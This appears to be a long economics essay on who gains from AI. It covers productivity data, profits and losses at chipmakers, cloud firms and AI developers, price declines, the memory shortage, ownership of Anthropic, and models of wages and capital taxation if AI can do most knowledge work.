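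### Faster productivity growth without a clear cause

US output per hour is growing faster than it did in the 2010s, but the link to AI is uncertain. In a paper for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson calculates that growth has risen from about 1.5 percent a year in that decade to about 2.2 percent since mid-2022. If the faster growth lasts for ten years, income per person will be about 7 percent higher than at the old rate. Productivity grew by nearly 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, when businesses were adopting computers and the internet.

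The acceleration began before ChatGPT, when spending on AI was still small. Syverson notes that Americans changed jobs and started businesses more often during the pandemic, which could have raised productivity by moving people into work where they produce more. AI may have contributed later, and he thinks this becomes more plausible the longer productivity growth stays high.

Syverson also checked whether productivity accelerated more in the sectors that use AI most. For each sector, he calculated how much its contribution to national productivity growth changed between 2007–19 and 2019–25, and compared that change with the share of firms using AI in 2025. Sectors that use more AI did tend to improve more, but the relationship is weak enough that it could be chance. Retail is the main exception, with a large acceleration and little AI use. Without retail, the relationship is more than twice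 as strong, though Syverson warns against dropping a sector because it is inconvenient.

Official figures may also understate what AI has done. Firms have to train staff and redesign their work before they benefit from a new technology. If a company employs a team for a year to build an office, the statistics count the building as output, but if the team spends the year reorganising the company around AI, the statistics count its hours and no output, so productivity appears to fall. Later, when the firm benefits from the reorganisation, its productivity appears to grow faster than it really does. Syverson calls this pattern the productivity J-curve, and his earlier work with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock suggests that the understatement can last more than a decade.

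The same costs could explain why, as Abo-Zaid argues, prices might rise where firms are adopting AI, even if AI eventually lowers them. But the J-curve fits weak and strong productivity figures equally well, so it cannot show that AI is working. Better evidence would need a record of each industry's spending on AI, which Highfill and Samuels call crucial and the national accounts don't yet have.

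## Chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers

Firms that save money with AI pay part of the saving to its suppliers. These suppliers could keep large profits for years, as Arkwright did under his patent, or lose them to competition, as the later cotton masters did. So far, their profits have depended on what they sell. In the autumn of 2026 the leading chipmaker made an operating profit of two-thirds of its sales, while the two best-known developers of AI models made operating losses.

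### Profits along the supply chain

AI reaches its users through a chain of businesses. Chipmakers design the processors that train and run the models, and memory makers supply the fast memory those processors need. Cloud companies install the chips in data centres and rent out the computing power, known as compute. Developers use it to train models, then charge customers for access. Other firms build products, such as Harvey's assistant for lawyers, on top of the models. Some companies do several of these jobs. Google, for example, designs chips, runs a cloud and develops its own models.

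| Layer | Main sellers | Latest quarterly revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, then AMD and the cloud companies' own designs | Nvidia: $115.8bn | +$77.5bn (67% of revenue) |
| Memory | Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron | – | – |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, then smaller firms such as Oracle and CoreWeave | AI profit not published separately | – |
| Models | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then developers of freely available models | Anthropic: $17.0bn | −$0.6bn (−3%) |
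| | | OpenAI: $10.0bn | −$10.9bn (−109%), before stock pay |
| Products | Many, mostly private | – | – |

The chip figures come from Nvidia's results for the quarter to 25 October 2026. Anthropic's come from the prospectus for its stock-market listing, which Nolan (2026) summarises in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from investor documents seen by the Wall Street Journal and are less certain.

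Nvidia's operating profit was almost three times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, so today's AI customers are not paying for most of it. Large cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products that quarter. They pay for chips with borrowed money and income from their other businesses because they expect AI to earn much more later. Accounting widens the gap, because Nvidia counts a sale at once, while a customer that uses a chip for five years counts a fifth of its price as a cost each year.

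Some of Nvidia's rivals are also its customers. Google and Amazon design their own chips and rent them to Anthropic, among others. Nvidia's forecasts also suggest that its best quarters may not last. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing, Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter, which is a week longer than usual. Revenue per week would grow by only about 4 percent, after total revenue rose 20 percent in the third quarter. Nvidia also expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products, to fall from about 75 percent to 71 or 72 percent. That would still be very high, and the fall is not clear evidence of competition, because a new generation of chips often costs more to make at first.

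Cloud companies earn money from AI developers by selling them computing power and by keeping a fee when customers buy the developers' models through their cloud accounts. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, reports that Anthropic has promised to spend about $121 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, however much compute it uses. The two commitments total about $27.5 billion a year. Sales through cloud accounts made up 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. The fees on these sales rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, so they came to at least a sixth of the company's $16.3 billion revenue in that period.

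Competition between models can therefore hide a lack of competition in the cloud services and chips they run on. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that a customer can choose among several models that all run on the same cloud or the same chips. His argument is general and includes few figures, but Anthropic's contracts are a good example of it.

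### Why the developers are not making more

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, although its revenue grew by 47 percent. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as attributing the loss to $5.0 billion spent on compute rented at short notice, which cost much more than compute under its long contracts, and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations. The loss would have disappeared if the short-term compute had been about 11 percent cheaper.

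Excluding the donations and pay in shares, Anthropic's operating margin was 15 percent, down from 19 percent in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the company profitable and notes that its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of the year. The $80.7 billion net loss for those months is misleading, since $72.4 billion of it came from revaluing notes that investors can convert into shares. But pay in shares is a real cost to the existing owners, so the adjusted margin overstates the company's profitability.

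OpenAI is much further from a profit. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) reports that its revenue jumped but its losses kept growing. It puts the loss at $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, down from $1.50 a quarter earlier. These figures leave out $2.6 billion of pay in shares. Losses may be worthwhile while a company is growing this fast, but they show that OpenAI is not yet turning its customers' savings into profit for its owners.

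The owners of scarce compute now receive part of what the developers might have earned, much as British landowners benefited from scarce land. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion, most of it to compute and infrastructure, partly to replace its expensive short-term contracts. If other companies also build a lot, compute will become cheaper and data centre owners will lose their advantage. If demand is lower than expected, Anthropic will still owe much of the money.

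There is less evidence on firms that build products with the models, because most of them publish no accounts. Their suppliers also compete with them. Anthropic, for instance, sells both its own coding tools and the models that other companies' coding tools run on. Among listed firms that use AI in their services, the Indian outsourcers have kept margins of around 18 to 21 percent, and clients have probably received most of the savings.

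### How fast the price of a given quality falls

The price of using a model that matches an older one's performance has fallen very fast. The 2025 edition of Stanford University's AI Index compared the prices of models that did as well as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge. The cheapest such model cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024, a 280-fold drop. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task.

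These figures probably overstate what customers gain. Developers can tune a small, cheap model to do well on a well-known test, and it may then do worse than the older model on ordinary work. But *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (Tadigotla, 2026) cites a study of sales data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can switch between models. That study also found sharp falls in price after allowing for quality, as well as many new sellers.

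Anthropic's accounts show a much smaller fall. Lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. At unchanged prices its revenue would have been about $17.6 billion, so its average price fell by roughly 3.4 percent in three months, or 13 percent a year at that rate. The two findings are compatible because most customers move to a better model that costs about as much as their old one did, rather than buying the old quality at a lower price.

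Open-weight models, which developers publish for others to download, push prices down further. Any company with suitable chips can run one without having to recover the cost of training, so competition between hosts drives the price towards the cost of computing. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming, and charged about a twenty-seventh of o1's price.

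This matters for profits because training is expensive and each extra use is cheap. Suppose a developer spends $3 billion on a model, which then earns $500 million a month more than it costs to run. The developer needs six months to recover its investment. If a free model of the same quality wipes out the margin after four months, the developer loses $1 billion. Arkwright had more than a decade before rivals could copy him freely, but an AI developer has to recover its investment before competitors catch up.

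A developer can also protect its lead by continuing to improve its model, signing long contracts or becoming part of a customer's daily work. But if many models became interchangeable, prices would fall to the cost of running them, and no developer could pay to train the next one. Some developers would then leave the business until the survivors could charge more. Besides open competition and lasting profits, a third possible outcome is therefore a few firms that charge high prices but earn only ordinary returns, because they have to keep paying for training.

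### Why total spending keeps rising

AI has become cheaper, but customers' bills have not fallen because they use so much more of it. If the price of a token falls by 90 percent and customers use 20 times as many tokens, they spend twice as much. The compounding formula from the market-report example gives a price elasticity of about 1.3 in this case.

An AI agent that writes a program may read files, test its work and try again for hours, which takes far more tokens than a chatbot's single answer. At unchanged prices, Anthropic's revenue would have risen by 52 percent in a single quarter. The company also reported "net revenue retention" of about 900 percent, which by the usual definition means that customers from a year earlier now spend nine times as much with it. About 250 customers had each paid more than $10 million over the previous twelve months.

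None of this growth gives a reliable estimate of the price elasticity of demand. Anthropic's average price hardly moved compared with the rise in use, so better models and new kinds of work must explain most of the increase. Demand for cotton cloth grew mainly because the same sort of cloth became cheaper, whereas AI customers are buying something that was not for sale a few years ago.

Growth is also uneven between sellers. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that in October OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

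### Whether cheaper models make cheaper products

A large fall in the inference price may barely change what final buyers pay. In the market-report example, the AI system accounted for $30 of a total cost of $550. If that fee fell by 90 percent and the whole saving reached buyers, the price of each report would fall by $27, or about 5 percent. The larger saving came earlier, when AI replaced six hours of an analyst's time.

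Buyers also receive less if sellers at each step keep part of the saving. If the developer passes on half of a fall in its costs, and the firm that builds the product passes on half of that, the buyer gets a quarter. Tadigotla simulated two sellers of AI that used simple learning programs to set their prices. When their costs fell by 30 percent, one seller passed on an average of 56 percent of the saving and the other 44 percent. Buyers did worse than they would have if each seller had chosen its best price given the other's. This small simulation of an invented market shows that two automated sellers can keep part of a saving, but not how OpenAI or Anthropic set prices.

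The gain may also come as better products. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models a single developer that sells to two competing firms. Each firm pays the developer to retrain the model on the firm's data, which improves the firm's product, and pays again whenever customers use that product. As compute becomes cheaper, consumer surplus and the developer's profit both rise, but the two firms may earn less. This is probably because each firm pays for extra training to win customers from the other, and if both do so, neither gains an advantage.

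The model also shows why forcing prices down does not always help buyers. If the two firms have to compete harder on price, they earn less from each improvement and may invest less in quality. In the model, stronger price competition helps buyers only when computing or data preparation is expensive. Making quality easier to compare helps buyers in every case, and it raises the developer's profit and lowers the two firms' profits.

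The model's most important assumption is that there is only one developer. If there were several, a firm could threaten to switch, and the developers would have to give up some of their profit. Even so, the model describes a plausible outcome in which AI users and AI developers both gain while the businesses between them do not.

### What chatbot users gain

Many people use chatbots without paying, so sales figures miss most of the benefit. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that generative AI had given Americans a consumer surplus of about $97 billion in 2024. They asked people to choose between keeping access for a month and giving it up for a sum of money, and varied the sum to find out how many would give it up at each price.

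The average user wanted about $98 to go without generative AI for a month. With about 82 million regular users, the yearly total is:

$98 × 12 months × 82 million users ≈ $96 billion

This supports the view that users receive much of the benefit, as Nordhaus found for earlier technologies. But the method has weaknesses. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Many participants in such surveys also know they will probably never have to carry out their choice. A minority who want very large sums can raise the average a lot, in which case the typical user gains much less than $98 a month.

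The estimate also counts some gains that are not really consumer surplus. An office worker who uses ChatGPT to finish reports sooner may ask for a lot of money to give it up because she fears falling behind at work, but she might ask for much less if all her colleagues gave it up too. The estimate also leaves out losses to other people, such as translators whose clients now use a chatbot. It covers 2024, and the surplus is probably larger now because the tools have improved and more people use them.

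### The memory shortage

AI has also made some things more expensive. The clearest example is memory chips, whose consumer prices rose by more than 170 percent in a year, according to the Richmond Fed. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's working memory, and they can use much of the same factory capacity to make memory for AI servers or for phones and computers. When AI companies offer higher prices, the three firms shift production towards servers. A new factory takes years to build, so total supply can barely rise in the meantime.

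A small increase in demand can then cause a large increase in price. If demand grows by a fifth, the effect is:

new price ÷ old price = 1.2^(1 ÷ (elasticity of supply + elasticity of demand))

If the supply elasticity is 0.1 and the demand elasticity is 0.2, the price rises by 84 percent. If both were 1, it would rise by less than 10 percent. These elasticities are illustrative, but they show why the price of memory can jump while the prices of most other parts do not.

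Higher memory prices raise the cost of cheap devices by the largest percentage. Suppose a $150 phone contains $25 of memory and a $1,000 phone contains $80. If the manufacturer pays 170 percent more for memory and passes on the whole increase, the cheap phone costs about $43 more, or 28 percent, and the expensive one $136 more, or 14 percent. The increase may be smaller, because large manufacturers buy under long contracts and can put less memory in each phone.

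People who have never used a chatbot therefore help pay for AI, and the money goes to the owners of the memory makers. The shortage should end as new factories open, or sooner if AI companies buy less. If the makers expand just as demand falls, their profits will disappear quickly, because one company's memory chips are largely interchangeable with another's.

### Who owns the AI companies

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 showed how concentrated the ownership is. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon held 14.6 percent and Google 13.4 percent. They had invested roughly $51 billion, and at the listing price of $83 a share their stakes were worth about $308 billion. Several suppliers, including Nvidia, AMD, Micron and TSMC, also bought shares. If competition takes away the profits of one company in the chain, some of its owners may still gain from their shares in another.

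Anthropic's seven co-founders each own about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Each stake was worth about $20 billion at the listing price, and the founders have promised to give away most of their wealth.

Control is even more concentrated. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the founders set up holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can choose a majority of the board, which limits the founders' power but does not change who receives the profits.

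These numbers understate how widely ownership is spread, because millions of people hold shares in Amazon, Google and Nvidia through pensions and investment funds. But they hold them in very unequal amounts. A saver with $5,000 in a fund that puts 5 percent of its money into Nvidia has $250 in the company, so she gains only $250 if Nvidia's value doubles.

### What the fall in AI shares shows

Share prices reflect the profits that investors expect, and those of AI companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. Nvidia lost 47.5 percent of its value, or more than $2.5 trillion, between 6 October and 20 November, as Bomey (2026) reports in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*. It was then worth roughly $2.8 trillion, or about 11 times its annual profit at the latest quarter's rate, down from about 20 times at the October peak. If profits stayed at that rate, buyers at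 the November price would earn about 9 percent a year. The price therefore suggests that investors expected little growth in Nvidia's profits, or feared that they would fall.

Other causes make this hard to interpret. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after a scandal, and US regulators were investigating the company's accounting, so some investors may have doubted the reported profits. Credit was also becoming more expensive. If investors want a return of 9 percent instead of 8, a company whose profits grow by 4 percent a year loses a fifth of its value, even if its expected profits stay the same.

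Investors still expected large profits from model developers, and they expected Anthropic to do far better than the cotton masters did. Its shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, still above the listing price but far below their first-day high of $115.10. The listing valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. At 20 times yearly profit, that valuation would require it to earn $75 billion a year, more than its yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate.

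On 4 December the Nasdaq share index fell another 2.4 percent. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions a delay to Nvidia's quarterly filing and news that OpenAI was behind its own revenue targets. If OpenAI fell behind because rivals forced it to charge less, its customers are keeping more of what AI saves them. If it fell behind because customers found AI less useful than they had hoped and bought less, there is less gain for them and OpenAI's owners to share.

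## If AI could do most knowledge work

In every past episode, machines took over some tasks and people moved to others, but the people who got the new work were often not those who had lost the old. History is a poor guide if machines can do the new work too. Ricardo wrote to McCulloch in 1821 that if machinery could do all the work, there would be no demand for labour. No economy has come close to that point, so arguments about it rest on models, which give different results because they start from different assumptions.

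### Capital that needs workers and capital that replaces them

The best-known recent argument is *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel (2025). It starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth becomes ever more concentrated because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when capital needed workers. Extra hammers are of little use without more hands to hold them, so plentiful hammers make hands more valuable. As owners added capital, wages therefore rose and the return on capital fell.

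A simple production function for a firm with 100 workers shows the difference:

output = $100,000 × [(machines^r + workers^r) ÷ 2]^(1 ÷ r)

The number r sets how easily machines can replace workers. If r is −1, the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and production needs both machines and workers. If r is 1, a machine does exactly what a worker does. In the table, competition sets each worker's pay equal to what one more worker would add to output.

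| Machines | Wage if machines need workers | Owners' income | Labour's share | Wage if machines replace workers | Owners' income | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $50,000 | $5.0m | 50% | $50,000 | $5m | 50% |
| 200 | $88,900 | $4.4m | 67% | $50,000 | $10m | 33% |
| 400 | $128,000 | $3.2m | 80% | $50,000 | $20m | 20% |
| 1,600 | $177,200 | $1.1m | 94% | $50,000 | $80m | 6% |

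If machines need workers, the owners earn less in total as they add machines. Trammell and Patel compare them to people who own wells in a desert. Each owner gains by digging another well, but if they all dig, the price of water falls so far that they earn less between them. If machines instead replace workers, owners with sixteen times as many machines earn sixteen times as much, and labour's share can shrink towards zero.

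Labour's share can fall while wages rise even if machines are imperfect replacements for workers, as long as the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1. With an elasticity of 2 (r = 0.5) and 1,600 machines, the wage is $125,000 and labour's share is 20 percent.

There is strong evidence that capital needed workers in the past. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not been a good substitute for labour in the United States. But those studies covered machines that could not think or maintain themselves. The forecast depends on what Trammell and Patel call full automation, in which every good or service has a machine-made version or a close substitute, and capital is abundant. That goes well beyond AI that does most knowledge work, because machines would also have to build, repair and power other machines.

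### Who would own the machines

If nearly all income came from capital, incomes would be as unequal as the ownership of capital. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0 if everyone has the same and close to 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. The richest 1 percent of Americans own 54 percent of those shares, and the poorer half own 1 percent. The highest Gini coefficient on record for any country's incomes is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

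Trammell and Patel expect the gap to keep growing, because the rich save more and can invest in private companies that are closed to small savers. Private firms held 19 percent of US corporate capital at the time of the essay, up from 8 percent in 2000. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which is importing machines for their underused workers to operate.

One reply is that the return on capital may not stay high enough for investors to keep adding more. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* points out that the return must exceed depreciation plus what savers demand for waiting, however much capital people have built up. Trammell and Patel themselves cite a finding that AI chips lose about 30 percent of their value each year. If savers want 5 percent, a $30,000 chip has to earn about $10,500 a year after running costs. If more chips compete for the same land and electricity,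 each one earns less, and investors stop adding them. Faster progress makes the required return harder to reach because chips become obsolete sooner.

Mowshowitz's reply, *Dos Capital*, lists other assumptions the forecast requires, including that the world stays stable, that wealth passes safely to descendants, and that the world continues to support humanity at all. He thinks some of these are unlikely to hold.

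### Tasks that only people can do

Another reply is that the remaining human tasks will limit the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks weak links. They calculate what would happen if machines could do some tasks in unlimited amounts while everything else stayed the same:

output after ÷ output before = [1 ÷ (1 − share of the economy automated)]^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

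Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country less than 2 percent richer. Unlimited cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise output by a little under a fifth. The gain from cognitive work rises steeply with σ. It is 50 percent at 0.5, and at 0.75 output more than triples.

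In this calculation, the automated work becomes so cheap that it earns nothing, and all income goes to the people and capital doing the remaining work. The owners of the AI would get almost none of the gain. But the calculation also assumes that displaced knowledge workers stay idle. If they moved into the remaining tasks, output would rise further, though the extra workers would hold down pay for those tasks, as newcomers did in handloom weaving.

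Jones and Tonetti also simulate the long run, where capital's share of income depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. The share eventually falls to zero if machines can never do 3 percent of tasks, stays near 36 percent in an intermediate case, and rises to 100 percent if machines can do everything. When automation continues at its historical pace, the three paths look the same for about 75 years, so today's statistics cannot show which one the economy is on. If machines everywhere improved as fast as computers have and could eventually do every task, growth would explode around 2060. These timings are very rough, partly because Jones and Tonetti estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over.

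AI may improve faster than the historical pace in some kinds of work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report by the testing organisation METR, found that publicly available models are rapidly getting better at the kinds of task involved in AI research and development, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure.

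But most of the economy does not consist of tasks like these. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) notes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Large gains therefore come only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, the tasks that limit total output.

AI research offers an early test of this argument. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) responds to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Davidson argues that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of the research without being held back by a shortage of computing power. He thinks this rules out the strongest bottleneck theories, though computing power could still become the limit later. Outsiders cannot easily check the result, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that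 METR found most informative. Even if it is right, it applies to research done on computers, and a hospital or a building site has many more tasks that AI can't yet do.

### Buyers who want a person

Even if machines could do everything, people might still pay for a human musician or waiter. Trammell examined this possibility in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). His example is a person who cares far more about machine-made goods than human-made ones:

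satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^−M) + (1 − e^−H)

In the model, if each person has one unit of human-made goods, those goods receive 9 percent of spending when each person also has one unit of machine-made goods, 52 percent when they have five and 99 percent when they have ten. People eventually have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing to them, so they spend their money on what is still scarce. Even a mild preference for human work could therefore keep labour's share high.

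Trammell nevertheless expects this preference to slow the fall in labour's share without reversing it. His formula assumes that machines only make more of the same things, whereas AI could keep inventing new ones. Coca-Cola's original drink had over half of US soda sales in 1940 and now has less than a fifth, because other companies developed so many alternatives. People also have limited time. Going to a concert by a human performer could mean missing better machine-made entertainment, so they might turn it down even if it were free.

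Today the preference for human work supports few jobs. Trammell calculates that wages in US arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6 percent of GDP. Buyers in the stock-image marketplace often chose AI images even though human ones cost the same. People may care more about who treats them in hospital than about who made a picture, but a few stars could earn most of the money spent on human work.

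### Land, energy and licences

Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, expects energy, land, minerals, computing infrastructure and trusted institutions to remain scarce even if AI can do most cognitive work. This scarcity would slow the growth of machines but not necessarily help workers. Landowners could receive the gain, as they received some of it in early nineteenth-century Britain, and workers would pay more for housing and heating. Trammell and Patel note that only about 5 percent of the world's income now goes to natural resources, and they see little sign of an increase. That share would rise if land or energy became the main limit on production.

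Licensing rules, such as those for auditors, can also keep human work scarce. They protect the pay of licence holders, but not that of the junior staff who prepare the accounts.

### When the cost of compute limits wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what happens when AI can do every kind of work and computing power keeps growing without limit. He is Acemoglu's co-author on displacement and new tasks, and sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. In his model people can still work, but nobody will pay them more than it would cost to have AI do the same job. Once machines can do all the work that growth depends on:

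output = value of a unit of compute × (units of compute + units needed to replace human work)

Suppose AI needs 20 units of compute to do an hour of an analyst's work, and each unit produces $4 of output. No employer will pay an analyst more than $80 an hour. If analysts work 1,000 hours at that wage and the economy has 20,000 units of compute, output is $160,000 and the analysts earn $80,000, or half of it. If compute grows to 2 million units, output rises to about $8.1 million, but the analysts still earn $80,000, now about 1 percent of output.

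In his model, Restrepo distinguishes work that growth depends on, such as producing food and energy, from work that need not expand for the economy to grow, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics. People may keep doing the second kind because it is not worth using compute on it, but their pay stays below the cost of replacing them. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the last tasks left to people are essential, so the pay for them rises with output. The models differ mainly on whether any essential task will always need a person.

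Restrepo also proves that total wages do not fall below their pre-AI level. A group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so in a competitive economy they must earn at least as much outside the zone as they would inside it. The proof holds only if labour and compute are the only scarce resources. If data centres bid up the price of land and electricity, people in the zone could no longer afford the amounts they used before.

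The proof also covers only the total, so some workers can still lose a lot. Wages adjust gradually if compute is the main limit on automation, but if compute is plentiful and AI's abilities are the limit, a worker's pay can drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that only people with her skill could do.

A worker whose pay falls may still be better off if knowledge work becomes cheap enough. Suppose her pay drops from $50,000 to $45,000 and she spends 15 percent of her budget on knowledge work such as legal advice, tutoring and software. If the prices of these fall by 80 percent, everything she used to buy costs $44,000, so she can buy slightly more than before. If she spends only 5 percent on them, it costs $48,000 and she is worse off. People with low pay usually spend most of it on housing, food and transport, so they would benefit less unless cheaper knowledge work also made those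 things cheaper.

### Workers who build AI and workers it replaces

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, July 2026) studies an earlier stage, in which people still have to build the AI. Its model has three types of worker. AI can replace substitutable workers, such as translators and routine coders. Complementary workers, such as machine learning engineers, build AI and also work in other industries. The rest, such as doctors and teachers, use AI but do not build it, and AI cannot replace them.

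As AI becomes more productive, doctors' and teachers' pay rises in line with GDP. Engineers' pay rises faster because other industries have to compete with AI companies to hire them. A translator cannot earn more than the price of AI that does the same work, so translators' pay falls. Retraining some translators as engineers would let more people earn the higher pay but would not narrow the pay gap between the two groups, because firms would respond by building more AI.

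Jackson and Kanik leave out the third group when they analyse taxes. The table applies their formulas to two groups of equal size and importance, of which only the engineers build AI. Pay is indexed to 100 when firms start using AI.

| AI productivity | Pay of substitutable workers | Pay of AI builders | Tax on builders that restores the others' old pay | Tax on builders that makes pay equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
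| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 50 | 200 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 16 | 25 | 400 | 19% | 47% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 9% | 49.5% |

The tax rate needed to restore the old pay rises at first and then falls. When AI productivity is 4, a builder earning 200 has to make up a loss of 50, which is 25% of the builder's pay. When it is 100, the loss is 90, but the builder earns 1,000, so the share is only 9%. Equalising pay needs a tax rate that keeps rising, because the pay gap before tax keeps widening.

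If a single company sells the AI, it keeps the price high and firms use less of it. Workers whom AI can replace then lose less, but the economy produces less. A tax on that company's profits cannot compensate these workers at first, because their pay starts to fall when the profits are still tiny. In Jackson and Kanik's example, the profits are large enough only when AI is about six times as productive as when firms began to use it. The losses at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that a tax on developers' profits alone would raise little today. But Jackson and Kanik say the taxes on AI builders can also apply to owners of other scarce inputs, such as computing equipment and energy. Those owners would include Nvidia's shareholders.

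The taxes do not reduce output only because the model assumes that people work the same hours whatever the tax rate. Its larger assumption is that AI cannot replace the people who build it, and METR's tests measure exactly that kind of work. If AI learns to do that work, builders' pay will fall too, the owners of computing power will receive more of the gain, and a tax on wages will raise much less.

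### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel propose a steeply progressive tax on capital in every country if capital comes to earn almost all income. They think it would be easier to justify than today's taxes, because society would no longer need to let people keep high incomes to encourage hard work. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the income from it.

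Trammell and Patel acknowledge that a capital tax would slow growth more than one does today, because when machines build machines, the economy grows only as fast as people reinvest. They therefore favour taxing large inheritances in particular. People seem to care less about money they leave to their heirs than about money they will spend themselves, so an inheritance tax should reduce saving less than a general capital tax would.

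The tax would also be hard to enforce. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax. If he puts all his new investment in the other country and earns 5 percent a year, it takes him around a decade to have twice as much capital there as in the country that raised its tax. If capital earns 100 percent a year, he can do it within a year. Robot factories would not need skilled local workers, so they could go almost anywhere. A tax haven that attracted most of the world's capital might soon outgrow the countries trying to sanction it.

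Land cannot move, and taxing it does not reduce the amount available. But nobody will want to own land or other natural resources if governments tax them at more than they earn. At today's income shares, taxes on land and natural resources could raise at most about 5 percent of income, far too little to offset a shift of nearly all income to the owners of machines.
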